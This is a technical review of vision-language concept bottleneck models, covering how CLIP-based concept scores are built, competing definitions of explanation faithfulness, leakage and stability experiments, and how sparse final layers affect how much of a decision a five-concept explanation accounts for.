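# Evaluating the faithfulness and sparsity of vision-language concept bottlenecks

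## How a concept bottleneck is built from a vision-language model

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is an image classifier that first scores an image on a set of named concepts, such as "orange legs" or "black wings", and then predicts the class from those scores alone. CBMs are appealing because a person can see which concepts raised the score of the predicted class, correct a wrong concept score, and see how the prediction changes.

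The first models called concept bottleneck models (CBMs) learned their concepts from human labels. These labels are expensive and most datasets have none, so later models, called label-free bottlenecks, take the concept names from a language model and the scores from a vision-language model, a network trained on images together with text. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 papers on CBMs, separates two tasks involved in any CBM: choosing the concepts and fixing what they mean (semantics), and detecting them in images (grounding). A label-free bottleneck relies on pretrained models for both tasks, and either can go wrong without the other. For example, the scores for a sensible concept may not match the image, or a well-trained detector may be given a concept that no photograph can show.

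### The 2020 model and its human labels

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, used a dataset of knee x-rays and one of birds. The bird dataset, Caltech-UCSD Birds or CUB, has since become the main benchmark for CBMs. It holds 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with human labels for 312 visual attributes. Koh and colleagues kept 112 binary attributes and cleaned them by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow gets the label "black wings". *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) points out that this vote introduces artifacts, since all images of a species then share the same concept labels. For example, a photograph that hides the bird's legs is still labelled with the species' leg colour.

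The bird model consisted of an image network trained to predict the 112 attributes and a single linear layer from attributes to species. Koh and colleagues trained the two parts independently, one after the other, or jointly with a weighted sum of the two losses. They reported task accuracy (species) and concept accuracy (attributes) separately. Training the parts one after the other gave a species error of 24.3% and an attribute error of 3.4%. Joint training reduced the species error to 19.9%, closing most of the gap to the 17.5% error of an ordinary network without concepts. A label-free bottleneck has no human concept labels, so only its task accuracy can be measured without extra work.

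### From photograph to class score

In *VLG-CBM*, Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024) print the explanation that their label-free model gives for a CUB photograph of a bobolink, a North American songbird. The explanation is a good example of the arithmetic.

The photograph x first passes through the backbone, a pretrained image network that is usually frozen. The backbone turns the pixels into an embedding z, a vector of d numbers that have no names attached (d is 512 for ResNet-18, the network used on CUB).

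The concept layer then maps the embedding z to k scores, one per concept. In its linear form, the layer is a k × d matrix W_c, and the scores are W_c z. Each row of W_c is a direction in the embedding space, and a concept's score is high when z points far along that direction. Several models normalise the scores by subtracting each concept's mean over the training images and dividing by its standard deviation. A normalised score of 2 means that the image's score is two standard deviations above the training mean for that concept.

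The final layer is a second matrix, W_F, with one row per class and one column per concept, plus a constant b for each class. The class scores are

W_F W_c z + b

and the class with the highest score is the prediction. (Normalisation only shifts and rescales the concept scores, so W_F and b can absorb it.) Each class score is a sum over concepts, and one term of that sum is the contribution of one concept:

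contribution of concept i to class j = (score of concept i) × (weight of concept i for class j)

An explanation lists the largest of these terms for the predicted class, usually five, and lumps the rest together. For the bobolink the terms are:

| Concept | Contribution |
|---|---|
| black v on the back | 4.30 |
| black and white striped head | 1.94 |
| black head and back | 0.27 |
| small round body | 0.07 |
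| NOT white stripes above the eyes | 0.01 |
| sum of other concepts | 0.03 |

The terms add up to 6.62, and adding the constant for "bobolink" gives the class score. A single concept contributes about two thirds of the sum. In the fifth entry, the score for "white stripes above the eyes" was negative, which Srivastava and colleagues interpret as the concept being absent and mark with "NOT". The contribution is still positive, so the weight must be negative too. This means that white stripes above the eyes count against "bobolink".

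The contributions in such a list add up exactly to the number the classifier uses, which many methods for explaining a finished network can only approximate. But each contribution is the product of a score and a weight, so a contribution of 4.30 could come from a score of 4.3 and a weight of 1, or from an unremarkable score of 0.5 and a weight of 8.6. A reader who takes it to mean "the bird clearly has a black v on its back" is assuming the score is high.

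### How CLIP compares an image with a text

Most label-free bottlenecks get their scores, directly or through one intermediate step, from CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), a vision-language model that OpenAI published in 2021. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for texts, which output vectors with the same number of entries. When both vectors are scaled to length 1, their dot product is the cosine of the angle between them, a number between −1 and 1. CLIP uses this cosine as the similarity between an image and a text, such as a photograph and the words "orange legs".

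The meaning of the number depends on how the encoders learned. Training uses batches of N images, each with its own text. CLIP computes the similarity of every image to every text in the batch and divides by a temperature τ, which gives an N × N table with entries S_ij = u_i · v_j / τ, in the notation of *DiffCLIP* (2025). For image i the loss is

−log [ exp(S_ii) / Σ_j exp(S_ij) ]

which is small when the image is closer to its own text than to the other texts in the batch. A second loss does the same for each text against all the images, and training minimises the average of the two. The only supervision is which text belongs to which image, as *Generative Models* (2026) notes.

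So CLIP is never trained on labels for whether a particular bird has orange legs. A text such as "a small bird on a branch" that came with another photograph counts as a mismatch for this one, even when it describes this one accurately. Adding the same constant to every entry of the table changes neither loss, because both depend only on differences between entries. Training therefore rewards a correct order among similarities but does not set a value above which a concept is present. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, converts the similarities to probabilities with a softmax over a list of candidate texts, so the probabilities depend on the list. For the same photograph and the same cosine, "orange legs" may be likely when compared with "grey legs" and unlikely when compared with "yellow legs".

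One experiment suggests that a concept's CLIP similarity to an image can be only loosely related to whether the concept is present. *Coarse-to-Fine Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) describes a model that infers an on-off indicator for each concept, at a coarse and at a fine level, and compares these indicators with CLIP similarities. At the coarse level, concepts with high similarity were on more often, but at the fine level, concepts with intermediate similarity were on more often. This mismatch doesn't prove that CLIP was wrong, because the indicators are themselves products of training for a classification task.

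### Where five models get their concepts and scores

The five models below, which recur in later comparisons, differ in how they handle this graded number.

**Post-hoc CBM.** *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) adds a bottleneck to an existing network. In the first version, people supply example images with and without each concept, often from a different dataset. A linear classifier separates the two groups in embedding space, and the vector c perpendicular to its boundary represents the concept. The concept's score is the projection of the image embedding z onto c, (z · c) / ‖c‖². The second version replaces the example images with concept names from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday knowledge, and uses CLIP's text embedding of each name as c. This works only when the backbone is CLIP's own image encoder. Both versions have a sparse final layer.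 A hybrid variant, PCBM-h, adds a direct path from the embedding to the class scores. On CIFAR-100 this raised accuracy from 60.0% to 69.1% with CLIP concepts, but the prediction then no longer depends on the concepts alone.

**LF-CBM.** In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Das and colleagues (2023) ask the language model GPT-3 for the features that matter in recognising each class. For most datasets, they also ask for things seen around the class and for broader categories. Filters then delete long phrases, near-synonyms, near-copies of class names and concepts that hardly activate CLIP on the training images, which leaves 211 concepts for CUB. The concept layer works on any backbone. Training adjusts W_c until each concept's scores across the training images follow CLIP's similarities for that concept. Agreement is the cosine similarity between these two sets of values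 after normalising them and cubing every entry, so the images with the most extreme values count most. If agreement on held-out images falls below 0.45, the concept is removed. An LF-CBM score is a prediction, from the backbone's embedding, of what CLIP would give, so it inherits CLIP's mistakes. The final layer is sparse, with 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class.

**LaBo**, introduced in *Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022), also starts from GPT-3, generating 500 sentences per class, which a second language model cuts into shorter phrases. A greedy search then selects the same number of phrases for each class, favoring those that CLIP associates with few classes and that together cover the variety of the candidates. The concept layer is not trained. The rows of W_c are CLIP's text embeddings of the phrases, and each concept's score is the plain dot product of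 its row with the image embedding. The final layer is dense because its weights pass through a softmax, which gives every concept a positive weight for every class. The usual setting of 50 phrases per class gives 10,000 concepts for CUB.

**LM4CV.** In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) considered that number far too large for anyone to check. Their method, which later papers call LM4CV, first learns a small set of K vectors that classify the images well while staying near the region of CLIP's text embeddings. It then replaces each vector with the nearest phrase from a pool written by GPT-3. Scores are cosine similarities between image and phrase, and the final layer is a dense linear classifier. LM4CV reached 60.27% accuracy on CUB with 32 phrases for all 200 species. The phrases are readable, but they are matched to the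 vectors only after the vectors have been learned for classification.

In **VLG-CBM**, Srivastava and colleagues take candidate concepts from a language model, as LF-CBM does, but replace CLIP's similarity with yes-or-no labels. Grounding DINO, a network that draws boxes around whatever a text describes, searches each training image only for the concepts listed for that image's class. A concept gets the label 1 if it has a box with confidence above 0.15 and 0 otherwise, and concepts that never get a box are dropped. The concept layer learns to predict these surrogate labels, which replace human labels, from the embedding, and a sparse final layer predicts the class from the concepts. Because the search is limited to the class's own list, a plainly visible feature gets the label 0 if the language model listed it only for other classes. The class label therefore influences the concept labels,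 much as it does in the majority vote on CUB.

Besides CUB, four datasets recur in the experiments. The standard versions of these four have no concept labels for their training images.

- CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small training images of everyday objects and animals in 10 classes.
- CIFAR-100 has the same number of training images in 100 finer classes.
- Places365 has 365 kinds of scene, from bedrooms to mountains, and well over a million training images.
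- ImageNet, of similar size, has 1,000 classes of objects and animals.

### Why class accuracy is not enough

Papers on CBMs have mostly reported class accuracy. Shuffling the concept names in a trained bottleneck, so that the row of W_c once called "orange legs" is now called "forked tail", would make nearly all the explanations false. It would not change any matrix or prediction, so class accuracy would stay the same. The names do not appear in W_F W_c z + b, so no measurement of its output can show whether they are correct.

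The concept names may still be right in practice, but good accuracy is weak evidence that they are. The final layer learns from whatever scores it receives, and those scores come from an embedding that is already good at the task. Oikarinen and colleagues trained a sparse classifier directly on the backbone's unnamed features, with the same 25 to 35 weights per class as their bottleneck. It scored 75.96% on the CUB bird dataset, while the bottleneck scored 74.31%. Concept scores can also carry task-relevant information beyond what their names convey, which is called information leakage. Yan and colleagues found that random English words did as well as GPT-3's phrases once there were enough of them.

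*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) also argues against using accuracy as the main measure of success. It shows that even random, meaningless concept layers can be competitive, and concludes that one has to examine the concept layer itself. For one CUB photograph, LF-CBM's explanation includes "orange legs" with a contribution of 0.99, but someone has to look at the photograph to check whether the bird has orange legs.

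## What it means for a concept explanation to be faithful

Suppose someone looks at the photograph and confirms that the bird has orange legs. LF-CBM's explanation could still mislead. "Orange legs" may have had little to do with the decision, or its score may have carried information about the species that has nothing to do with legs. Papers use the word "faithful" for at least five different properties:

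- **The score matches the image.** "Orange legs" scores high when the legs are orange and low when they are not.
- **The listed concepts account for the decision.** Without them, the class would lose most of the support that made it win.
- **The score carries nothing beyond its concept.** Two birds with equally orange legs get the same score, whatever their species.
- **The explanation is stable.** A little noise in the image, or a synonym in the concept list, leaves it nearly unchanged.
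- **People find it plausible.** The listed concepts look like sensible reasons for the class.

Researchers who study explanations of other neural networks have long distinguished plausibility from faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. One of its examples is a model with an added text generator trained on human-written explanations. The generator may write convincing text, but nothing guarantees that the text describes what the model did. The paper says a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when explanations have legal consequences.

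*Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) points out that a faithful explanation need not give a good reason for a prediction. If a classifier recognises gulls by the sea behind them, a faithful explanation lists the sea.

### Measuring whether the listed concepts account for the decision

According to *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), definitions of faithfulness for CBMs and for methods that score input features vary in detail, but most measure how the output changes when someone alters whatever the explanation marks as important. *FACE* (2025), which extracts concepts from ordinary networks, removes the highlighted concepts and measures how far accuracy falls. A large fall means the model relied on them.

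Infidelity, a measure that *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) restates, treats the explanation as a forecast. The explanation is a vector φ with one number per input, s(x) is the model's score for input x, and I is a random change to the input:

infidelity = E_I [ ( φ · I − [s(x) − s(x − I)] )² ]

The term φ · I is the change the explanation predicts, and the bracketed term is the change that occurs. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the two.

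A CBM with a linear final layer has zero infidelity if the concept scores count as the input and φ is the row of final-layer weights for the predicted class. Subtracting I from the concept scores then lowers the class score by exactly φ · I. If the explanation shows only five concepts, any infidelity comes from the concepts it leaves out. But infidelity would still be zero if the concept names were shuffled, so it doesn't measure what the scores mean. Two of the three definitions below focus on that question.

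### Three published definitions

Schmalwasser and colleagues define faithfulness for the concept layer alone. They write f(x) for the backbone's embedding of image x, π_θ for a concept layer with weights θ, and c for the true concept labels. The layer is faithful if θ minimises

E_(x,c)~P_task [ L(π_θ(f(x)), c) ]

where L is a loss that measures disagreement between scores and labels, and P_task is the distribution of images and concepts in the task itself. A layer that learned "striped" from pictures of fabric may recognise striped fabric perfectly and still be unfaithful on birds. Schmalwasser and colleagues add that a faithful layer outputs the expected value of each concept given the image. If 70% of the images that look like this one show orange legs, the score should be 0.7. The final layer does not appear in the definition, so a concept layer can be faithful whatever the classifier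 does with its scores.

The definition is relative to what the backbone retains. If the backbone has discarded leg colour, even the best possible layer will score leg colour badly, but that layer still meets the definition because it minimises the error. The definition also depends on the labels. With CUB's majority-vote labels, a layer can reduce its error on photographs that hide the legs by inferring the species from its plumage and predicting the usual leg colour, so its score can match the label even though the image doesn't show the legs.

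*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand et al., 2026) follows *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* in treating an explanation as faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning. For a concept bottleneck model (CBM), this requires that the model detect its concepts correctly and that each score represent only its intended concept, without leakage. The paper distinguishes task leakage, in which scores carry extra information about the class, from inter-concept leakage, in which a score carries more information about other concepts than their natural correlation explains.

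Their example comes from a model that sorts news articles with photographs into Sports, Music, Food and Technology. Early in training, the concept "athletic performance" scored highest for Sports, as it should. But its scores also differed systematically between Music, Food and Technology, though nothing about athletics should make food articles score differently from music articles. A final layer could use those differences to distinguish food from music, and the explanation would then list athletic performance as a reason for the prediction. Later in training, with a leakage penalty applied, the score distributions for these three classes nearly merged.

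In this experiment, Moreau and colleagues' "true" concept values are surrogate labels, which they used models to compute from the similarity of each image and text to the concept names. Detection counts as correct when it agrees with these labels, so the error can be low even if the labels are wrong.

Lai, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful Vision-Language Interpretation via Concept Bottleneck Models*, define faithfulness mainly through stability. They take a trained LF-CBM and replace its concept layer W_c with a new one, W̃_c, while the final layer stays the same. For an image x, let g(x) be the original concept scores, g̃(x) the new ones, and y(·) the class prediction that the final layer makes from a set of scores. V_k is the share of the k highest-scoring concepts that two score vectors have in common, and D is a distance between predictions. The new layer is a "Faithful Vision-Language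 Concept" (FVLC) model if it meets four conditions for every image:

| Property | Condition |
|---|---|
| Similarity of explanation | V_k1(g̃(x), g(x)) ≥ β1 |
| Stability of explanation | V_k2(g̃(x), g̃(x) + ρ) ≥ β2 for every ρ with ‖ρ‖ ≤ R1 |
| Closeness of prediction | D(y(g̃(x)), y(g(x))) ≤ α1 |
| Stability of prediction | D(y(g̃(x)), y(g̃(x) + δ)) ≤ α2 for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ R2 |

The changes ρ and δ apply to the concept scores, not the image. Lai and colleagues reason that any disturbance, whether in the image or in the concept words, eventually affects the scores. They need the closeness condition because scores with the same ranking can differ greatly in size. For example, the scores (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.9, 0.051, 0.049) put three concepts in the same order but can lead to different predictions.

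None of the four conditions uses true concept labels. The standard of comparison is the original LF-CBM, so if that model gives a grey-legged bird a high score for "orange legs", a new layer meets the similarity condition better if it does the same. The conditions also rank concepts by score rather than contribution, so a concept can be among the top k even if its weight for the predicted class is zero.

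### The stability experiments

Lai and colleagues trained FVLC layers with a loss that has one term for each condition, and compared them with the original LF-CBM on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CUB and Places365. They disturbed the models in three ways:

- GPT-3 replaced 5% or 10% of the words in the concept set with synonyms.
- They added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to the text encoder's embeddings of the concepts.
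- They added noise of the same size to the normalised pixels of the images.

For each disturbance they computed the relative change in the concept scores, ‖c₁ − c₂‖ / ‖c₁‖, where c₁ and c₂ are the scores before and after. They did the same for the class outputs. The results for CUB include the weakest one:

| Disturbance (CUB) | LF-CBM: concept scores | FVLC: concept scores | LF-CBM: class outputs | FVLC: class outputs |
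|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of words | 0.126 | 0.011 | 0.185 | 0.002 |
| 10% of words | 0.232 | 0.012 | 0.341 | 0.002 |
| text noise | 0.143 | 0.011 | 0.173 | 0.002 |
| image noise | 0.171 | 0.010 | 0.223 | 0.002 |
| 5% of words + text noise | 0.144 | 0.098 | 0.179 | 0.002 |
| 10% of words + text noise + image noise | 0.195 | 0.022 | 0.354 | 0.045 |

Lai and colleagues report that the change in concept scores fell by an average of 90% across all datasets. The exception was CUB with 5% new words and text noise, where it fell by only about a third. Oddly, the harsher combination of 10% new words and text noise gave a much smaller change, 0.019. Both results recurred when they repeated the experiment three times with newly generated concept sets.

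Accuracy barely reflected these changes. Replacing 10% of the words changed LF-CBM's class outputs on CUB by 34% but lowered its accuracy only from 74.23% to 73.97%. FVLC's accuracy was 73.92% under the same disturbance.

Some of the 23% change in LF-CBM's concept scores may be ordinary variation between training runs. An LF-CBM uses its concept words only during training, so new words can affect the scores only through a newly trained concept layer. Lai and colleagues report no control in which they retrain the model with nothing changed.

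### Is stability evidence of faithfulness?

If replacing one concept with a synonym changes the order of the concepts listed for a photograph, that order cannot depend only on what the photograph shows. This instability is a reason to doubt the explanation, but it may come from the model itself. In Lai and colleagues' experiments, LF-CBM's class outputs changed along with its concept scores, so an explanation that stayed the same would have misdescribed the model.

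Stability is much weaker evidence for faithfulness. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, list the two as separate requirements, and *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) shows why stability can't replace faithfulness. It measures sensitivity as the largest change in an explanation within a small neighbourhood of the input. A constant explanation has the lowest possible sensitivity, even though it gives the same and possibly nonsensical output for every input. The paper also shows that reducing sensitivity in the right way can lower infidelity too, so the two aims need not conflict.

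A random projection also shows that concept scores can be stable under Lai and colleagues' tests and still mean nothing. Its weights do not depend on the concept words, so if the weights and the number of concepts stay the same, replacing words with synonyms would change the scores by exactly zero, which is better than every FVLC result in the table.

The similarity condition excludes most random projections and constant explanations, since they would rank concepts differently from the original LF-CBM. But this check is only as reliable as the original model's concept scores, which these experiments did not compare with true labels. The experiments are good evidence that training can make a label-free bottleneck more stable, but they do not establish whether its concept scores are correct.

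### Three constructed cases

**An accurate score that also encodes the class.** Species A and B have orange legs and species C does not. The concept layer gives "orange legs" a score s of 1.02 for A, 0.98 for B and 0 for C. With a threshold of 0.5, every bird gets the correct concept label. Now let the final layer compute these class scores:

- A: 1000s − 1000
- B: 0
- C: 50 − 100s

When s = 1.02, the scores for classes A, B and C are 20, 0 and −52, so A wins. When s = 0.98, they are −20, 0 and −48, so B wins. When s = 0, C wins. The classifier can therefore distinguish three species using one concept. Its explanation for choosing A is orange legs, but B has orange legs too. The concept score matches the image, but it also carries information beyond whether the bird has orange legs.

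Concept accuracy would not reveal this, and even the squared error is only 0.0004 for A and B. One could detect the problem by checking whether the scores predict the species better than the true concept labels do. One could also replace 1.02 with the true value of 1, an intervention that makes A and B tie at zero. Moreau and colleagues propose this kind of intervention as a practical test of faithfulness.

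A concept score can be wrong without any leakage. Suppose that the score for "orange legs" responds to warm evening light, and that every species appears in such light equally often. The score is wrong for many photographs, but it contains no information about the species or the other concepts, so a leakage measure would not detect the error. Class accuracy might not fall either, because a trained final layer can give a useless concept a weight near zero and use the others.

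Comparing each photograph's scores with its true labels would expose the error. An oracle head, a final classifier fixed to the correct rule for mapping true concepts to classes, would also expose it. This head cannot learn to ignore "orange legs", so wrong scores lead to wrong classes. Schmalwasser and colleagues found in their measurements that unfaithfulness and leakage can each occur without the other.

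An explanation can list plausible concepts that do not drive the decision. Suppose a hybrid model like PCBM-h, which has a direct path from the embedding to the class scores, classifies a photograph of a bobolink. The concepts contribute 0.4 to the bobolink score and the direct path contributes 5.6. The runner-up class scores 2.0, all from its direct path. The explanation lists a black face and white wing patches, both visible in the photograph, and a birdwatcher would find it plausible. The concept scores may be correct and free of leakage, and the list may be stable. But without the concepts' contribution, the model would still predict bobolink, by 5.6 to 2.0, so the listed concepts do not account for the decision.

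Ratings would not reveal this, since the list is both true and sensible. Infidelity would not reveal it either if the test altered only concept scores, because the weights still predict the effect of every such change exactly. Deletion would reveal it, because "bobolink" still wins by 5.6 to 2.0 with all concept contributions removed. A bottleneck without a direct path can fail in the same way if the five listed concepts contribute little and hundreds of small contributions from other concepts decide the class.

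## Why a dense final layer makes explanations uninformative

LaBo's explanations have this problem in an extreme form. Its final layer is dense, so all of its concepts contribute to every class score and no five of them can contribute much. Srivastava and colleagues print the explanations of several models for the same three CUB photographs. For the first photograph, LaBo lists five concepts with a contribution of 0.02 each:

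- "beautiful bird with a brightly colored body"
- "small, plump songbird with a short tail and a pointed bill"
- "beautiful bird with a brightly colored plumage"
- "one of the most beautiful north american songbirds"
- "colors are very vibrant and beautiful"

All the other concepts together contribute 41.25. The list therefore accounts for 0.10 out of 41.35, or about 0.24% of the sum. (Each 0.02 is a rounded figure, so the true share could lie anywhere between 0.18% and 0.30%.)

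LF-CBM has a sparse final layer. Its five listed contributions for the same photograph are 1.77, 1.66, 1.37, 1.29 and 1.01, which add up to 7.10, and its other concepts contribute 4.22. Here the list accounts for about 63% of the sum. The other two photographs give the same share for LaBo and lower ones for LF-CBM:

| Photograph | LaBo: listed five | LaBo: all others | LaBo: share listed | LF-CBM: listed five | LF-CBM: all others | LF-CBM: share listed |
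|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 41.25 | 0.24% | 7.10 | 4.22 | 63% |
| 2 | 0.10 | 41.69 | 0.24% | 7.18 | 5.12 | 58% |
| 3 | 0.10 | 42.29 | 0.24% | 5.50 | 5.53 | 50% |

Elsewhere in the paper, Srivastava and colleagues say the share of LaBo's top five concepts is usually less than 0.01%. Their printed examples show a share more than 20 times as large, though still tiny.

Part of the gap between LaBo and LF-CBM comes from how they scale their scores. LF-CBM subtracts each concept's average over the training images, while LaBo uses the raw CLIP similarity. Suppose a phrase has an average similarity of 0.24 and this photograph scores 0.25. LaBo multiplies the whole 0.25 by the weight, even though a typical bird photograph would score 0.24. Much of the 41.25 may come from this average similarity, which provides little information about the species.

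Oikarinen and colleagues made a fairer comparison by keeping LF-CBM's concept layer and training a dense final layer on ImageNet. For a photograph of a toy poodle, the dense model predicted "miniature poodle" with a class score of 25.29. Its explanation lists "long, curly hair", but also "a ram", "a cygnet" and "a marshmallow", and the last entry combines 4,512 other concepts. They report that the top five concepts explain only a few percent of a decision in the dense model, but often 60–70% in the sparse one. So a dense final layer leaves most of the decision unlisted even when the scores have the same scale.

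The share doesn't make sense when contributions have different signs. For the first photograph, LM4CV's four largest contributions add up to 375.64 and its unlisted concepts add up to −171.50, so the listed concepts account for more than the whole sum. An entry for "other concepts" is also a net sum, so a value near zero can hide large contributions that cancel.

### Training a sparse final layer

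A final layer becomes sparse if its training makes non-zero weights costly. LF-CBM and VLG-CBM both use a method from Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, who developed it to make ordinary networks with unnamed features easier to debug. The backbone and the concept layer stay fixed, and training looks for the W_F and b that minimise

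average cross-entropy + λ R_α(W_F)

R_α(W_F) = (1 − α) · ½ ‖W_F‖₂² + α ‖W_F‖₁

Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, is small when the model gives the correct class a high probability. R_α is the elastic net penalty. Its L2 part, ‖W_F‖₂², is the sum of the squared weights, and its L1 part, ‖W_F‖₁, is the sum of their absolute values. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, and α sets the mix of L1 and L2. Oikarinen and colleagues use α = 0.99, so the penalty is almost entirely L1. *Show and Tell* (2025) trains its final layer with the same loss, and *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) also uses α = 0.99.

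The L1 penalty produces exact zeros. The L2 penalty pushes a weight less as it shrinks, so the weight ends up small but not zero. The L1 penalty pushes equally hard at any size, so a weight stays at zero unless changing it lowers the cross-entropy by more than λα per unit of weight.

The L2 term matters when concepts overlap. If "orange legs" and "orange feet" have identical scores, weights of 1 and 0 give the same class score as weights of 0.5 and 0.5, and the L1 penalty is 1 in both cases. The L2 term, half the sum of the squared weights, is 0.5 in the first case and 0.25 in the second, so it favours sharing the weight. At α = 0.99 this preference is weak. A concept missing from a sparse explanation may still be relevant, because the model may have used a near-copy of it.

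Wong and colleagues' solver, GLM-SAGA, takes a small step that lowers the cross-entropy and then adjusts every weight w as follows:

- If w > t, it becomes (w − t) / (1 + u).
- If w < −t, it becomes (w + t) / (1 + u).
- Otherwise it becomes 0.

Here t = γλα and u = γλ(1 − α), where γ is the step size. If t = 0.01 and u = 0.0001, a weight of 0.500 becomes about 0.490 and a weight of 0.008 becomes zero. The solver assumes normalised concept scores. Without normalisation, a concept with scores ten times as large would need only a tenth of the weight, so its L1 penalty would also be a tenth as large.

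GLM-SAGA solves the problem for a series of values of λ. It starts at λ_max, where every weight is zero and the model has only its constant terms. It then lowers λ to a thousandth of λ_max in 100 steps, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, and starts each step from the previous solution. Concepts enter the model as the penalty weakens. *Take 5* (2023), which uses the same solver, describes the result as a series of linear classifiers of decreasing sparsity. On one GPU, the whole series took 33 minutes for CIFAR-10 and about six hours for ImageNet. A standard solver on a CPU took nearly 13 hours for CIFAR-10.

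Researchers then have to choose one classifier from the series. Wong and colleagues took the sparsest one whose accuracy on held-out images was within 5% of the best. Oikarinen and colleagues aimed for 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class, and Srivastava and colleagues for an average of five. *Sparse Linear Concept Discovery Models* (2023) objects that such thresholds are ad hoc and specific to each application. This matters for reading an explanation because LF-CBM's listed share of 63% depends partly on the sparsity its makers chose.

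### Do sparse layers help people debug a model?

Wong and colleagues tested this with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Workers saw pictures illustrating five features that a network uses to recognise an ImageNet class, and each feature's weight, but not the class name. They guessed which of three photographs the network would score as the best match. They were right 63.02% of the time with a sparse final layer and 35.61% of the time with a dense one, while random guessing would give 33.33%. The advantage remained when the correct photograph came from a different class (57.33% against 30.64%), so workers were not relying only on recognising the object.

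The dense layer used 2,048 features per class, and the sparse layer used about 39 on average. In both conditions, workers saw five features drawn at random from those whose weights were more than 5% of the largest. They therefore saw a far smaller part of the dense model. Someone who reads a list of five concepts from LaBo similarly sees only a small part of that model.

Wong and colleagues studied two language models that classify comments as toxic or not. The first was known to treat mentions of religions, nationalities and other identity groups as evidence of toxicity, and the second had been trained to avoid this. The researchers gave each model a sparse final layer and looked at the words that activated its main features. In the second model, identity words made up 43% of the words that activated features counting against toxicity. This suggested that the model had learned to treat mentions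 of identity groups as a sign of harmlessness instead of ignoring them.

Adding the word "christianity" to the end of toxic comments that the model had classified correctly changed its prediction to non-toxic in 74.4% of cases. In the model's original dense version, the same edit changed the prediction in 62.2% of cases. The dense version had the same fault, but its features made the fault much harder to see.

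When Wong and colleagues replaced a word in a positive sentence with one that activates the same feature in the opposite direction, the predicted sentiment reversed 73.1% of the time with the sparse layer and 52.2% with the dense one. Workers shown images that strongly activate a feature could also identify a shared pattern in 20% more cases when the feature came from the sparse layer.

In a further experiment on ImageNet, setting a single feature to zero corrected more than 30% of the sparse model's errors. Workers judged that the feature behind the wrong prediction matched the image in 70.70% of cases, compared with 16.63% for a randomly chosen feature. This suggests that people can often understand such errors, but the experiment had no dense model for comparison.

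All of these experiments used unnamed features, so they are evidence for sparse final layers and not for the accuracy of concept names.

### Keeping only the five largest weights

Even a list that covers 63% of the class score may not account for the decision, because the prediction depends on the margin over other classes. In LF-CBM's first example, the contributions total 11.32. If the runner-up class scored 10.00 and the constants were equal, the margin would be 1.32. The unlisted contributions total 4.22, which would exceed that margin and be enough to change the outcome.

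Srivastava and colleagues tested this on CUB. For each class they kept the five weights with the largest magnitude, set all the others to zero, and counted how many predictions differed from those of the original model:

| Model | Changed predictions |
|---|---|
| VLG-CBM | 0.12% |
| LF-CBM | 49.21% |
| LaBo | 81.40% |
| LM4CV | 98.34% |

Choosing among the 200 species at random would change about 99.5% of predictions, so LM4CV's five largest weights preserve almost none of its predictions. LF-CBM's sparse layer does much better, but its predictions still change for about half of the photographs.

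VLG-CBM's near-zero score follows almost entirely from how it was trained. Before the test, Srivastava and colleagues had already limited it to an average of five non-zero weights per class, a count they call the number of effective concepts (NEC), but they did not limit the other models this way. The test removes nothing from a class with five or fewer weights, so the score is above zero only because some classes have more. Any of the other models would also score close to zero after the same training, so the comparison shows the effect of a sparse final layer and not of VLG-CBM's better concept labels.

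The test also keeps the largest weights for each class, whereas an explanation lists the largest contributions for one photograph. A concept with a modest weight and an extreme score can therefore appear in the explanation but be removed in the test. The test also prunes every class at once without readjusting the remaining weights. This may affect LaBo in particular, since removing nearly all of its positive weights can lower the baseline scores of some classes more than others. Some of its changed predictions may come from these uneven reductions.

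Wong and colleagues had run a more informative version in 2021. They measured accuracy with only the strongest features of each class, and again with only the remaining ones. They used ten features for images and five for text:

| Task | Final layer | All features | Strongest only | Remaining only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | dense | 74.03% | 58.46% | 55.22% |
| ImageNet | sparse | 72.24% | 69.78% | 10.84% |
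| Ten scene classes | dense | 83.30% | 83.60% | 81.20% |
| Ten scene classes | sparse | 77.40% | 77.40% | 10.00% |
| Positive or negative sentences | dense | 91.51% | 53.10% | 91.28% |
| Positive or negative sentences | sparse | 90.37% | 90.37% | 50.92% |

In the sparse models, the strongest features give nearly the full accuracy and the rest give little or none. In the dense scene classifier, the ten strongest features are enough to match the full model, but the model does almost as well without them. A list of those ten would pass the 2024 test or come close, so it is useful to also measure accuracy with the strongest features removed.

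### Explanations made of absent features

An LF-CBM explanation for a bird with a yellow head includes "NOT a red crest on the head", which contributes 0.99, the same as "orange legs". As in the bobolink's explanation, the contribution is positive because both the concept's score and its weight are negative.

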